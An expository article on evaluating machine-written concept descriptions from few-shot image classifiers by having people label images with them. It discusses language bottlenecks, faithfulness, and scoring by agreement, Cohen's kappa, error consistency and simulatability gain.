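# Testing machine-written descriptions of visual concepts by having people classify images with them

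## How a classifier can predict from a written description, and what the human test adds

A few-shot classifier learns a new category from a handful of example images, called its support set. Some of these classifiers generate a concept description from the support set, such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle", and then use it to label new images. Because the description is in ordinary English, researchers can give people only the description, ask them to label new images with it, and measure the agreement, which is the share of images on which a person's label matches the model's. This procedure tests human simulatability, meaning how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanation.

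*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) shows several trials from a classifier of this sort. In one, four pictures of coloured shapes all fit the rule "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse". The model receives the pictures but not the rule, and infers the description "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle". It then correctly labels a fifth picture as a member of the category.

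In the human test, a person sees only that sentence and the fifth picture, and looks for a red semicircle with something red to its right. If the picture contains one, the person answers yes and agrees with the model. If it contains no semicircle, the sensible answer is no, which disagrees with the model's correct label. In that case the sentence was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, even though it was all the model carried over from the four pictures.

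### From four images to a sentence, and from the sentence to a label

The classifier has one network for reading sentences and another for writing them. Andreas and colleagues trained both on ShapeWorld, a generator of artificial scenes with four or five coloured shapes each. Every concept is a spatial relation between two shapes. A grammar produces the true captions from a vocabulary of 30 words. The networks trained on 9,000 problems, each with its images and true caption.

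The reading network is the interpretation model, f(x; w). It takes an image x and a description w and outputs the probability that the image fits the description:

f(x; w) = σ( enc(w) · rep(x) )

Here rep(x) is a list of numbers computed from the image by a pretrained vision network with two further layers on top. A recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, turns the description into a list of the same length, enc(w). The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights of f to make the following sum small over all training problems i and their images j:

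sum over i and j of L( f(x_ij; w_i), y_ij )

The label y is 1 if the image belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise, and the loss L is large when f gives the right label a low probability. Throughout this phase, w_i is the true caption, so f learns what "ellipse" or "above" refers to only from how captions are paired with images.

The writing network is the proposal model, q, and it runs in the opposite direction. It averages the representations of the support images and generates a sentence from the average:

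q(w | x1, …, xn) = dec( w | average of rep(x1), …, rep(xn) )

Training raises the probability that q gives to the true caption of each problem. Andreas and colleagues describe q as essentially an image captioning model, except that it captions a set of pictures.

After training comes a new concept, with four images and no caption. The model draws ten candidate sentences from q. For each candidate it runs f on the four support images and adds up the losses, and it keeps the candidate with the lowest total:

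w* = the candidate w that minimises L( f(x1; w), y1 ) + … + L( f(x4; w), y4 )

All four support images are positive examples, so every y equals 1, and with a logarithmic loss the total is −[ log f(x1; w) + … + log f(x4; w) ]. In an invented example, one candidate gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the four images, for a loss of about 0.54. Another gets 0.99 on three images and 0.2 on the last, for a loss of about 1.64. The model keeps the first candidate, which fits all four images fairly well, because its loss is lower. It then computes f(x5; w*) for the fifth image without using the support images again.

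This selection step favors sentences that make f output high probabilities on four positive images, without measuring whether people would find the sentence right. A description true of nearly every picture would score as well as the correct rule, because the step uses no negative examples. The only safeguard is that q was fitted to true captions, so it seldom produces anything so vague. f also uses the numbers in enc(w) rather than the meaning a person gives to a word like "semicircle", and how each word affects those numbers depends on training.

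### What the ShapeWorld results left open

The test set contained 1,000 new problems, and the fifth image belonged to the concept in half of them, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The model labelled 70% of the test images correctly using its own inferred descriptions and 78% using the true descriptions. The best baselines reached 64%; one of them compared the new image with the average of the support images and used no language. On the validation problems, the model did about as well on concepts that had never appeared in training (72%) as on familiar ones (70%), so it was not just retrieving captions it had seen in training.

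The description was correct in the condition where f reached 78% accuracy, so the other 22% are errors f made in applying a true description to a simple picture. A person who applied the same description without error would be right every time and so would agree with the model on only 78% of the images. This is one reason to keep a person's accuracy separate from their agreement with the model.

The gap between a description and the classifier's behaviour is harder to measure when the description is inferred. Andreas and colleagues report that the inferred descriptions rarely matched the true ones, although the labels were often correct. They offer two reasons. First, the description language is ambiguous, so different sentences can fit the same images. Second, a partly correct description can be enough to produce the right label. If the concept involves a circle and the candidate image has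 none, a description that gets only the circle right still yields the correct "no".

The trials in their appendix, which they did not hand-pick, show that an inferred description can differ from the true rule in wording alone or in meaning as well. For the true rule "a white ellipse is to the left of a green cross", the model inferred "a green cross is to the right of a white ellipse". Anyone applying either sentence would give identical labels. For a magenta triangle to the left of a magenta pentagon, the inferred sentence left out the pentagon's colour, which can change the label only for images with a pentagon of another colour in that position. In another trial, the rule was a red circle above a magenta semicircle, but the inferred description was "a green triangle is above a red circle", and the model accepted an image that it should have rejected. If that image did show a green triangle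 above a red circle, a person using the description would have accepted it too, and the two would have agreed on a wrong answer.

Counting matches between sentences treats all of these cases the same. Having people classify images with the sentences distinguishes them, because a person's labels change when a rewording is damaging but not when it is harmless.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the best sentence for the model is not necessarily the best one for a person. In an experiment on editing strings of letters, the model scored 80% on validation problems with sentences it had sampled and selected itself, and 75% with reference descriptions written by human workers. Andreas and colleagues point out that the workers sometimes wrote things like "I have no idea", which would explain some of the difference. But the model also used its own interpreter to choose among 100 candidates,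 so part of the advantage may come from sentences that suit that interpreter in particular. The accuracy figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Andreas and colleagues present the approach as more interpretable as well as more accurate, and say the descriptions are useful for debugging when the model makes mistakes. Their experiments measure accuracy, but they report no test in which people used the descriptions. It therefore remained an open question whether a person could predict the classifier's outputs from the description it generated.

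### Where the description stands in relation to the prediction

What such a test can reveal depends on how the classifier uses the description. *Learning with Latent Language* uses a language bottleneck, meaning the support set can affect later predictions only through the concept description. This can be checked by deleting the support images once the description is written and seeing whether the predictions stay the same. In this system they must, because the description w* is the only information about the new concept that f(x5; w*) receives.

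Recent systems that look similar often fail the check. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver for Bongard problems, puzzles from a 1970 book that each show six drawings that follow a rule and six that do not. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, proposes rules in English. A second stage turns a rule into short Python programs, fits their numerical settings to the example drawings, and labels held-out drawings with the programs that score best, provided they get at least 90% of the examples right. For a rule about "elongated" shapes, then, the threshold for "elongated" comes from the drawings rather than the sentence. When no program fits well enough, the solver shows the example drawings to the vision-language model again and uses its label. Both routes are side channels, meaning that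 the example drawings influence predictions other than through the meaning of the description. A person given only the rule has neither the threshold nor the drawings, and may disagree with the solver for that reason alone.

Other classifiers are designed to use the description and the images together. *Improving Few-Shot Image Classification Using Machine- and User-Generated Natural Language Descriptions* (Nishida, Nishida and Nishioka, 2022) describes one called LIDE. It generates a caption from an image, encodes the caption with a language model, and merges the result with the image's representation before classifying. They tested it on bird photographs, with five species to choose from and one example of each, so random guessing would be 20% accurate.

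LIDE reached 67.53% accuracy with its generated captions. When Nishida and colleagues replaced these with captions written by people, accuracy rose to 73.08%, and with captions drawn at random it fell to 58.89%. The captions clearly affected accuracy, but even with the wrong caption attached to every bird the model got well over half of the answers right, which it can only have done from the pixels. Images were also more useful than text when the system had only one of them: accuracy was 62.22% with images only and 49.60% with text only. A person given only the captions would therefore lack the more informative of LIDE's two inputs. The captions also describe single images and do not state a rule for a species, so a human test would need instructions for using the caption of one bird to make a decision about another. Recent systems such as *VT-FSL* (2025) still combine text and images. *VT-FSL*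 prompts a large language model with a class name and the support images to produce a structured definition of the class, which then supplements the visual evidence.

A post-hoc description is one written for a classifier that does not use it to predict. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) give a clear example in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*. They wanted to know why language had helped Andreas and colleagues' classifier, so they built a version, called language-shaped learning, without the bottleneck. During training, their network has to produce the true description from its image representations. At test time, they discard the sentence generator and classify by comparing images.

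| System | Input to the classifier at test time | ShapeWorld, % correct | Birds, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without language | Images | 60.59 | 57.97 |
| Learning with Latent Language | Description | 66.60 | 53.96 |
| Language-shaped learning | Images | 67.29 | 61.24 |
| LIDE | Images and description | not tested | 67.53 |

The first three rows are from Mu and colleagues, who enlarged the ShapeWorld test set to 4,000 problems. The last is from Nishida and colleagues, whose system also used a pretrained language model. On ShapeWorld, the bottleneck kept its lead of about six points over the baseline, but language-shaped learning did at least as well without a bottleneck. On birds, the bottleneck fell below the baseline. Mu and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from training the image representations to predict language, and that making predictions through a sentence could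 hurt performance, especially with few captions to learn from. Some of the bird descriptions were fluent and accurate, while others had factual errors.

They also shuffled the words of the training captions, which mattered for birds but surprisingly little for ShapeWorld. They explain that the network can often infer the relation from the shapes that keep turning up in the examples. The experiment shows that a network can do well on ShapeWorld with little help from the grammar a person uses to work out which shape is to the left of which. It does not settle how f treats word order, because it tested language-shaped learning and not the bottleneck.

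If the sentence generator in language-shaped learning were kept on, it would write descriptions much like those of the bottleneck model, as Mu and colleagues note, because the two generators have the same structure. But those descriptions would not affect the labels. The wording of a description therefore doesn't show whether the classifier uses it to choose a label.

Nishida and colleagues compared LIDE with a version whose classifier never receives the generated text. The two versions produced captions that were about equally good on standard captioning scores. LIDE, however, tended to classify images more accurately when their captions were better, with rank correlations between 0.31 and 0.47 depending on the captioning score. Without the text input, the correlations were 0.11 to 0.22. This only suggests that better captions improve classification, because they computed the correlations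 over 30 groups of images, and a clear photograph might produce both a good caption and a correct label without one causing the other.

Methods for large vision-language models now also use plain language to store what they learn from a few examples. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that builds an ensemble of text prompts from a few labelled images and then transfers the prompts to a different model. The paper reports that an earlier prompt-based method lost the gains from its examples when its prompts were transferred. Text tuned for one model can therefore work less well with another, and a person differs from the original model even more.

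### Simulatability, plausibility and faithfulness

The word "simulatability" has an older meaning that can cause confusion. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called a whole model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A short decision tree meets this definition, but the model in *Learning with Latent Language* does not, because nobody can work through a 16-layer vision network by hand. The older meaning is still in use, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models.

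The test with human readers derives from a proposal in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). In the proposed task, called forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output", so the score measures agreement with the model rather than correctness. The passage describing the task does not use the word "simulatability", which later authors applied to it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives the definition now in common use, which is how well humans can predict a model's outputs from its explanations.

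Concept descriptions suit forward simulation better than many explanations do. An explanation written for a single prediction can reveal the answer, as "it has the red breast of a robin" does. A bottleneck classifier uses a description fixed before it receives the test image, so the description cannot hint at that image's label. LIDE's captions could, because the system generates them from the image being classified.

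Explanations can also be judged on plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg credit the distinction to earlier work, including *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017), which separates "descriptive" explanations, which stay as close to the model as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the user. As an example of plausibility without faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg give post-hoc text from a separate component that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar ones. Nothing ties this component's output to how the model decided.

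Causal faithfulness is a more specific requirement than Jacovi and Goldberg's. It requires that the content of the description produces the predictions, so that changing the description changes them accordingly. The opening trial shows how much this can differ from plausibility. "A red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" is not a very plausible account of four pictures that share a red ellipse to the right of an ellipse, yet the model did produce its label from that sentence. Testing whether the label depended on the sentence's meaning would take an intervention, such as replacing "semicircle" with "cross" and checking how the labels change. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that still needs verification, and this applies equally to a model with a language bottleneck.

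The human test is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline that human judgement has no place in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would not need it, but the guideline concerns verdicts on the quality of an explanation. In forward simulation, a person uses the description to predict the model's outputs, and the predictions are checked against the actual outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing approaches to faithfulness, under the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Without this strong assumption, systematic disagreement still counts against a description, but agreement does not show how the model arrived at its labels.

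People's opinions of a description can be a poor guide to how well they can predict with it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that users' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in simulation tests. Hong and Roth found a similar gap for a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Their 28 participants predicted the model's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study was small and did not involve images, but its results are a good reason not to treat people's sense of having understood as a measure of whether they have.

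According to *RuleForge* (2026), which introduces a new set of visual-rule problems, existing evaluations chiefly check either whether a model classifies new images correctly or whether it can state the rule. Langenfeld and colleagues did both. Two raters judged each stated rule correct or incorrect, and by that count the best system solved 51 of 99 problems, against an average of 47 for people. The raters did not have to sort drawings with the rules. Langenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a model might claim to separate spirals from non-spirals but in practice rely on some other cue. Their remedy is to replace the sentence with a program, which a computer can run to check the link between rule and label. If the rule stays in English, someone has to read it and apply it to make that check.

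## Choosing what to score: agreement with the model, accuracy, or gain from the description

Once people have used a description to classify a set of images, every image has a true label, a label from the model and a label from a person. Comparing these labels in pairs gives three scores.

The model's accuracy compares its labels with the true ones. It shows whether the classifier works and needs no human participants. People's accuracy compares their labels with the true ones, and shows whether they can use the description to apply the concept. Agreement compares people's labels with the model's. It is the only one of the three that measures simulatability, which is whether someone who has the description can predict the model's labels, but it is hard to interpret without the two accuracy scores.

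### A worked example with 200 images

Suppose a test has 200 images, 100 of which belong to the concept. The model labels 60 images wrongly, so its accuracy is 70%. People using its description give each image one label and get 50 wrong, so their accuracy is 75%. How often the people and the model agree also depends on how many images both label wrongly. Call that number k.

With only two possible labels, a person and a model that are both wrong about an image have given it the same label. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The model alone is wrong on 60 − k images and the people alone are wrong on 50 − k, which makes 110 − 2k disagreements:

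agreement = 1 − (110 − 2k) / 200

The value of k can be anything from 0 to 50. If the two sets of errors are independent, people should be wrong on about 25% of the model's 60 errors, the same rate as on images in general, so k should be about 15.

| Shared errors (k) | Disagreements | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of the model's errors that people repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 45% | −0.10 | 0% |
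| 15 | 80 | 60% | 0.20 | 25% |
| 50 | 10 | 95% | 0.90 | 83% |

The accuracies are the same in every row, but agreement ranges from 45% to 95%. In the first row, people and the model are both right most of the time but agree less often than two coin flips would. In the last row, the model also makes every mistake that people make. This happens when a description is wrong in the same way as the classifier, as it may have been in the ShapeWorld trial with the green triangle. Reporting only people's accuracy would give 75% for all three rows.

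### Cohen's kappa

The kappa column corrects agreement for the amount that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement, and p_exp is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their "yes" rates but chose their images at random. p_exp equals the product of the two "yes" rates plus the product of the two "no" rates. If the model and the people each label half of the images "yes", p_exp is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Agreement of 60% then gives κ = (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

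The correction matters most when few images fit the concept. Suppose the model accepts 20 of 200 images, and people also accept 20, but only 2 images are in both sets. The model and the people disagree on 36 images and agree on 164, or 82%. Since p_exp is also 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, kappa is 0, even though the raw agreement is much higher than the 60% in the table. A person who ignored the description and rejected every image would agree with the model on 90% of the images and also have a kappa of 0.

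Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost all the ratings are the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Because 52 of the 53 matching ratings were "yes", kappa was only 0.18. In the paper's rearranged version of the data, with 27 matching "yes" ratings and 26 matching "no" ratings, agreement was still 88% but kappa was 0.77.

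Statisticians often treat this as a defect of kappa and have proposed alternatives. One is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which for two labels is 2 × p_obs − 1. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares several others and finds that two of them stay close to raw agreement even when all of the agreement is on one label. That is a reason to avoid them when testing a description. The adjusted kappa would be 0.80 for the person who rejected everything, although that person learned nothing from the description. It is more useful to supplement kappa with the agreement on each label separately, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* recommends for a related statistic. In the example with 20 accepted images, people agreed with the model on 90% of the images it rejected but only 10% of those it accepted.

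Kappa compares two labellers at a time, so *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), a study of explanations for vision models, calculated it for every pair and reported the average. In a description test, the natural equivalent is to calculate kappa between each person and the model.

A positive kappa can still be misleading. In the middle row of the table, kappa is 0.20 even though people and the model followed the true labels independently and made unrelated errors. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that when two labellers use the labels equally often, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have copied from the other if it had drawn the rest at random. People would therefore get the same kappa by copying a fifth of the model's labels and choosing the rest at random.

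Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, deal with this by applying kappa to whether each answer is correct, and call the result error consistency. The observed overlap is the share of images on which both labellers are right or both are wrong, which for two labels is the same number as agreement. Only the chance term changes, because it now comes from the two accuracies:

p_exp = 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60

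The three rows then score about −0.38, 0 and 0.88, and the row with unrelated errors correctly scores 0. The difference is even clearer for the perfect reader from the previous section, who would agree with Andreas and colleagues' model on 78% of images but repeat none of its errors. Ordinary kappa would be 0.56, while error consistency would be 0.

Klein and colleagues show a weakness of error consistency, which is always 0 when exactly one labeller is perfect, however accurate the other is. It also cannot be high when the two labellers' accuracies are far apart. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares vision models with people, points out that raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. Pairs of people in that study had an average error consistency of only 0.489, ranging from 0.150 to 0.812, so 1 is not a realistic target for a person and a model either.

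### Gain over people who see no description

Kappa works out a chance level from the labels. A comparison group measures a more relevant baseline directly, by having people predict the model's labels without the description. The gain is the difference:

gain = agreement with the description − agreement without it

This is the score that Hong and Roth used for language-model explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide it by the largest gain that was possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

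normalized gain = gain / (1 − agreement without the description)

The formula has the same form as kappa, but the baseline is measured rather than calculated. In the middle row of the table, people agree with the model on 60% of images. If the comparison group could only guess, it would agree on 50%, so the gain would be 10 points and the normalized gain 20%, the same as kappa. If the comparison group had other information, such as the support images, and agreed on 58%, the gain would be 2 points and the normalized gain about 5%. Readers therefore need to know what the comparison group saw to interpret a gain.

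*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a human study of explanations for image classifiers, uses an older way to normalize, dividing the first group's score by the second's. The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show how much room for improvement there was. Going from 50% to 60% and from 80% to 96% both give 1.2, although the first removes a fifth of the wrong predictions and the second removes four fifths. Normalized gain shows this difference but is unstable when the baseline is high. With a baseline of 90%, one extra percentage point of agreement adds ten points to the normalized gain, so it is safer to report both groups' agreement as well.

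Human results show why the baseline is worth measuring. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, before people saw any explanation, they correctly predicted 62.67% of a model's outputs for film reviews and 70.74% for tables of personal data. Only one of ten combinations of explanation method and data type gave a clear gain. LIME, which lists the features that weigh most in a prediction, added 11.25 points on the tables, with a 95% margin of 8.83. Without the baseline, readers might have credited a final score of around 80% entirely to the explanation.

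A good description can produce a low gain if the model's behaviour is easy to guess without it. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that after a language model was trained to match its behaviour to its stated rules, another model could predict 78.5% of that behaviour without seeing the rules, up from 73.0%. This left less room for the rules to improve the predictions. The gain also depends on the reader. When Hong and Roth used language models as predictors, explanations improved the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger one did better without them.

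Averages can also hide descriptions that mislead people. Mayne and colleagues tested explanations from 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of related cases. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, with normalized gains between 11.0% and 36.5%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The equivalent in an image test is to count the descriptions with negative gain.

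Even a large average gain may not come from anything specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and most of the gain remained. The normalized gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models, and by less for the other families. The same could happen with concept descriptions, because any correct description of a concept will help people agree with a classifier that is usually right.

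### Why the model's errors matter most

A person can agree with the model on an image it labels correctly just by recognising the concept. If the model labels an image wrongly, a person who knows the true concept will disagree with it, and agreeing requires making the same mistake. A description of the concept and a description of the model therefore lead people to different labels only on the images that the model gets wrong.

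The 200-image example shows how much an overall gain can conceal. Take the middle row again, with a comparison group that guesses:

| Images | Agreement with description | Agreement without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 that the model got right | 105 (75%) | 70 (50%) | +25 points |
| 60 that the model got wrong | 15 (25%) | 30 (50%) | −25 points |
| All 200 | 120 (60%) | 100 (50%) | +10 points |

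The whole gain comes from images that the model got right. On images it got wrong, the description made people worse at predicting the model's answer, because it helped them see the correct one. The description is therefore good for learning what the concept is, but worse than no description for learning when the classifier will fail.

The share of the model's errors that people repeat also needs a reference point, because people who guess at random repeat half of them. Subtracting people's error rate on the images the model got right provides one. Guessers are wrong on 50% of each set, so the difference is 0. It is also 0 in the table's middle row (25% minus 25%), but 83 points in the row with 50 shared errors (83% minus 0%). If people copied the model on some share of the images and otherwise made errors at a constant rate, the difference would equal the share they copied.

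Many test sets contain too few model errors for a precise estimate, so some researchers oversample them. *Evaluating Explainable AI* used equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in the tests where people predicted outputs for new inputs, so a person who always gave the true label would score 50%. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, use a similar balance and point out that a score of 70% requires agreement on at least 40% of the errors, even if agreement on the correct cases is perfect.

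Poché and colleagues also found that language models standing in for people scored above 70% on several text datasets when given only the task and the class names, with no explanation and no examples of the model's behaviour. They must have matched many errors of the model being explained without any information about it. Some inputs are hard or have doubtful labels, and independent readers make the same mistakes on them. In an image test, a half-hidden shape could have the same effect. Agreement on errors is therefore evidence for a description only to the extent that it exceeds the agreement of people who did not see the description.

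A test with more than two categories should count a model's error as repeated only when the person gives the same wrong answer. If a photograph shows a robin, and the model answers "wren" while a person answers "finch", both are wrong but they do not agree. Error consistency counts this as a match because it is based only on whether each answer is correct.

### Descriptions that give the answer away

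*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that if people can see an explanation during the test and it reveals the prediction, it gets a perfect score even if they learn nothing else about the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a correction for explanations in plain language. A simulator, either a person or a model, predicts each output three times: from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. An explanation is classed as leaking if it is enough on its own for a correct prediction.

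They then calculate the gain separately for the two classes and take the plain average:

LAS₁ = average gain over the leaking explanations

LAS₀ = average gain over the non-leaking explanations

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy from 80% (72 correct) to 100%, a gain of 20 points. On the other 10, they lower it from 60% to 40%, a loss of 20 points. Overall accuracy rises from 78% to 94%, but LAS is 0 because it averages the two groups' changes equally, so the gain from the many leaking explanations doesn't obscure the loss from the few misleading ones.

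The correction changed the ranking of real explanations. On a set of common-sense questions, the simulator predicted 92.31% of outputs when given explanations that one model wrote after choosing its answer, compared with 90.11% when given explanations written by people. The model's explanations had an LAS of −1.31, compared with 14.73 for the human ones. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself, and estimate that about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked. Their simulator was a language model. When three of the researchers did its task for 600 items, their judgements of leakage correlated fairly well with the simulator's (0.53), but their scores for individual explanations correlated less well (0.29).

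The method applies directly to captions like LIDE's, where "a robin" reveals the answer when the choices are five species. A bottleneck classifier has a single fixed description, so a person who has no image can only make the same guess every time. If that guess is "yes", it is correct for exactly the images the model accepted. The leakage test would then sort images by the model's label, and LAS would be the average of the gain on accepted images and the gain on rejected ones.

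This average is still useful because it removes the effect of having unequal numbers of accepted and rejected images, though it does not detect leakage. In the earlier example with 20 accepted images, people agreed with the model on 10% of those and on 90% of the 180 it rejected. Compared with a group that guesses, the overall gain is 32 points, although kappa is 0. The gains for the two labels are −40 and +40 points, so their average is also 0.

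A fixed description can give away the category. If a bird classifier writes "a goldfinch", a birdwatcher can use what they already know about goldfinches and will agree with the model wherever the model is right. The name does not reveal which other yellow birds the model mistakes for goldfinches, though a description such as "a small yellow bird with black wings" might. Poché and colleagues built a baseline that explains each class by naming it. In tests that replaced the class names with neutral codes, this baseline outscored every real explanation method, even though it contained nothing about how the model worked. They add that deleting the names would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms can also reveal the category.

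The closest equivalent of leakage adjustment for concept descriptions is to sort them by whether they name the category and report the gain for each kind separately. A comparison group that receives only the true category name also helps. A description that consists of this name then cannot show a gain beyond noise, but one that names the wrong category, such as "a canary" for goldfinches, still can, because people learn something from it about the model's errors. Concepts without an everyday name, such as ShapeWorld's spatial relations, rarely need this control.

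### Scores to report together

No single number separates a description that states the concept well from one that predicts the model well. A report of a human test should include:

- the model's accuracy and people's accuracy against the true labels;
- agreement, both overall and separately for the images the model accepted and rejected, with Cohen's kappa;
- the share of the model's errors that people repeated, next to people's error rate on the images the model got right;
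- the same figures for people who saw no description, and the gain on all images and on the model's errors;
- separate gains for descriptions that name the category, if there are any.

Of these, the gain on the model's errors comes closest to measuring what people learned about the model in particular. It is also among the least certain, because it uses the fewest images. Kappa is noisy too, so every score needs an interval. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% interval for error consistency was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

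If researchers publish eight counts for each group of participants, one for every combination of true label, model's label and person's label, readers can recalculate the accuracies, agreement, kappa, error consistency and gains. To calculate uncertainty intervals, readers also need the individual answers, because each person labels many images and several people may label the same image.

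## Choosing the images and the comparison groups

No published study appears to have had people label images using the descriptions inferred by a language-bottleneck few-shot classifier, then compared their labels with the classifier's predictions. A few experiments are similar. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (2024), 20 people rebuilt images on a drawing canvas from a model's descriptions, and they were faster and more accurate when the model followed a rule from the bottleneck method. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), 15 people used model-written descriptions to pick one image out of ten, but each description covered a single image rather than a concept. An older experiment on image clusters comes closest to a classification test.

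### People sorting images into a network's own clusters

*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) tested whether people can recognise groups of images that neural networks form without human labels. The images came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories. One network, SeLa, sorts images into 3,000 clusters while it learns to represent them. Another, MoCo, only learns representations, so the researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to group these into 3,000 more clusters.

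Each question showed two images in random order, one from a cluster (x₀) and one from outside it (x₁). The participant also saw either ten example images from the cluster or one short description of it, and chose the image that fitted better. The score for a description D is therefore

C = probability that a person picks x₀, given D, x₀ and x₁

Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The correct answer is whichever image the network put in the cluster, so accuracy measures how often people agree with the network.

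Laina and colleagues wrote 20 questions per cluster and collected three answers to each. Someone who answers many questions about one cluster can start to learn it from the images, so the researchers allowed each person only one description question per cluster per day. This limit requires many participants, and the whole study had 25,829 for about 12,000 questions.

The machine-written descriptions were chosen after the clusters were formed. A separate captioning model wrote a caption for every image, and for each cluster the method kept the caption closest in meaning to the cluster's other captions and furthest from captions in other clusters. SeLa and MoCo never received these captions, so the words had no part in forming the clusters. A high score means only that people can predict the cluster from the words.

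To see how the scores varied, Laina and colleagues grouped the clusters by purity:

purity = 1 − H / log K

H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the cluster, which measures how mixed they are, and K is the number of possible labels. A cluster whose images all share one label has a purity of 1. The table shows percent agreement for three of the seven purity ranges, with ten clusters per network in each range. The images from outside the cluster were chosen at random, except in the last column.

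| Purity | Network | Human-written description | Machine-written description | Ten examples | Ten examples, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | SeLa | 84.2 | 78.7 | 71.8 | 55.3 |
| 0.3–0.4 | MoCo | 78.3 | 83.7 | 89.8 | 56.8 |
| 0.5–0.6 | SeLa | 94.3 | 94.5 | 97.2 | 71.8 |
| 0.5–0.6 | MoCo | 96.5 | 92.7 | 96.5 | 62.5 |
| 0.9–1.0 | SeLa | 98.8 | 97.3 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
| 0.9–1.0 | MoCo | 98.5 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 74.8 |

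In the purest clusters, people did about as well with a machine-written caption as with anything else. In the least pure ones, they did better with human-written descriptions for SeLa and with machine-written ones for MoCo. Both kinds average about 81% over the two networks, and I would not rank them based on only ten clusters per row. More interestingly, people did better with either kind of description than with the ten example images for SeLa's least pure clusters. Laina and colleagues explain that a phrase like "low quality photo" can convey such a group better than a few of its images do.

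The 97% looks better than it is, partly because choosing between two images is easier than labelling one. A person who has no idea where a concept ends can still tell which of two images fits it better. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, gives a rough conversion for a person with no bias towards either answer:

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2)

accuracy on single images = Φ(d/2)

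Here d is how far apart members and non-members are in the person's impression of fit, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With this conversion, 97.3% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 91% on single images, and 78.7% to about 71%. A few-shot classifier labels images one at a time, so a test of its descriptions should normally ask people to do the same.

The other reason is that the comparison images were random. The most common caption, "biological species perched on a branch", was chosen for 27 SeLa clusters and 36 MoCo clusters. It describes each of them poorly, but it is usually enough to pick a bird over a random photograph. SeLa's 3,000 clusters had only 2,136 different captions, and MoCo's had only 2,070. When Laina and colleagues had people rate the captions from 1 to 5, some captions of highly coherent clusters got low ratings because the captioning model could not name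 fine-grained categories, but people seldom need such a name to choose between a cluster member and a random image.

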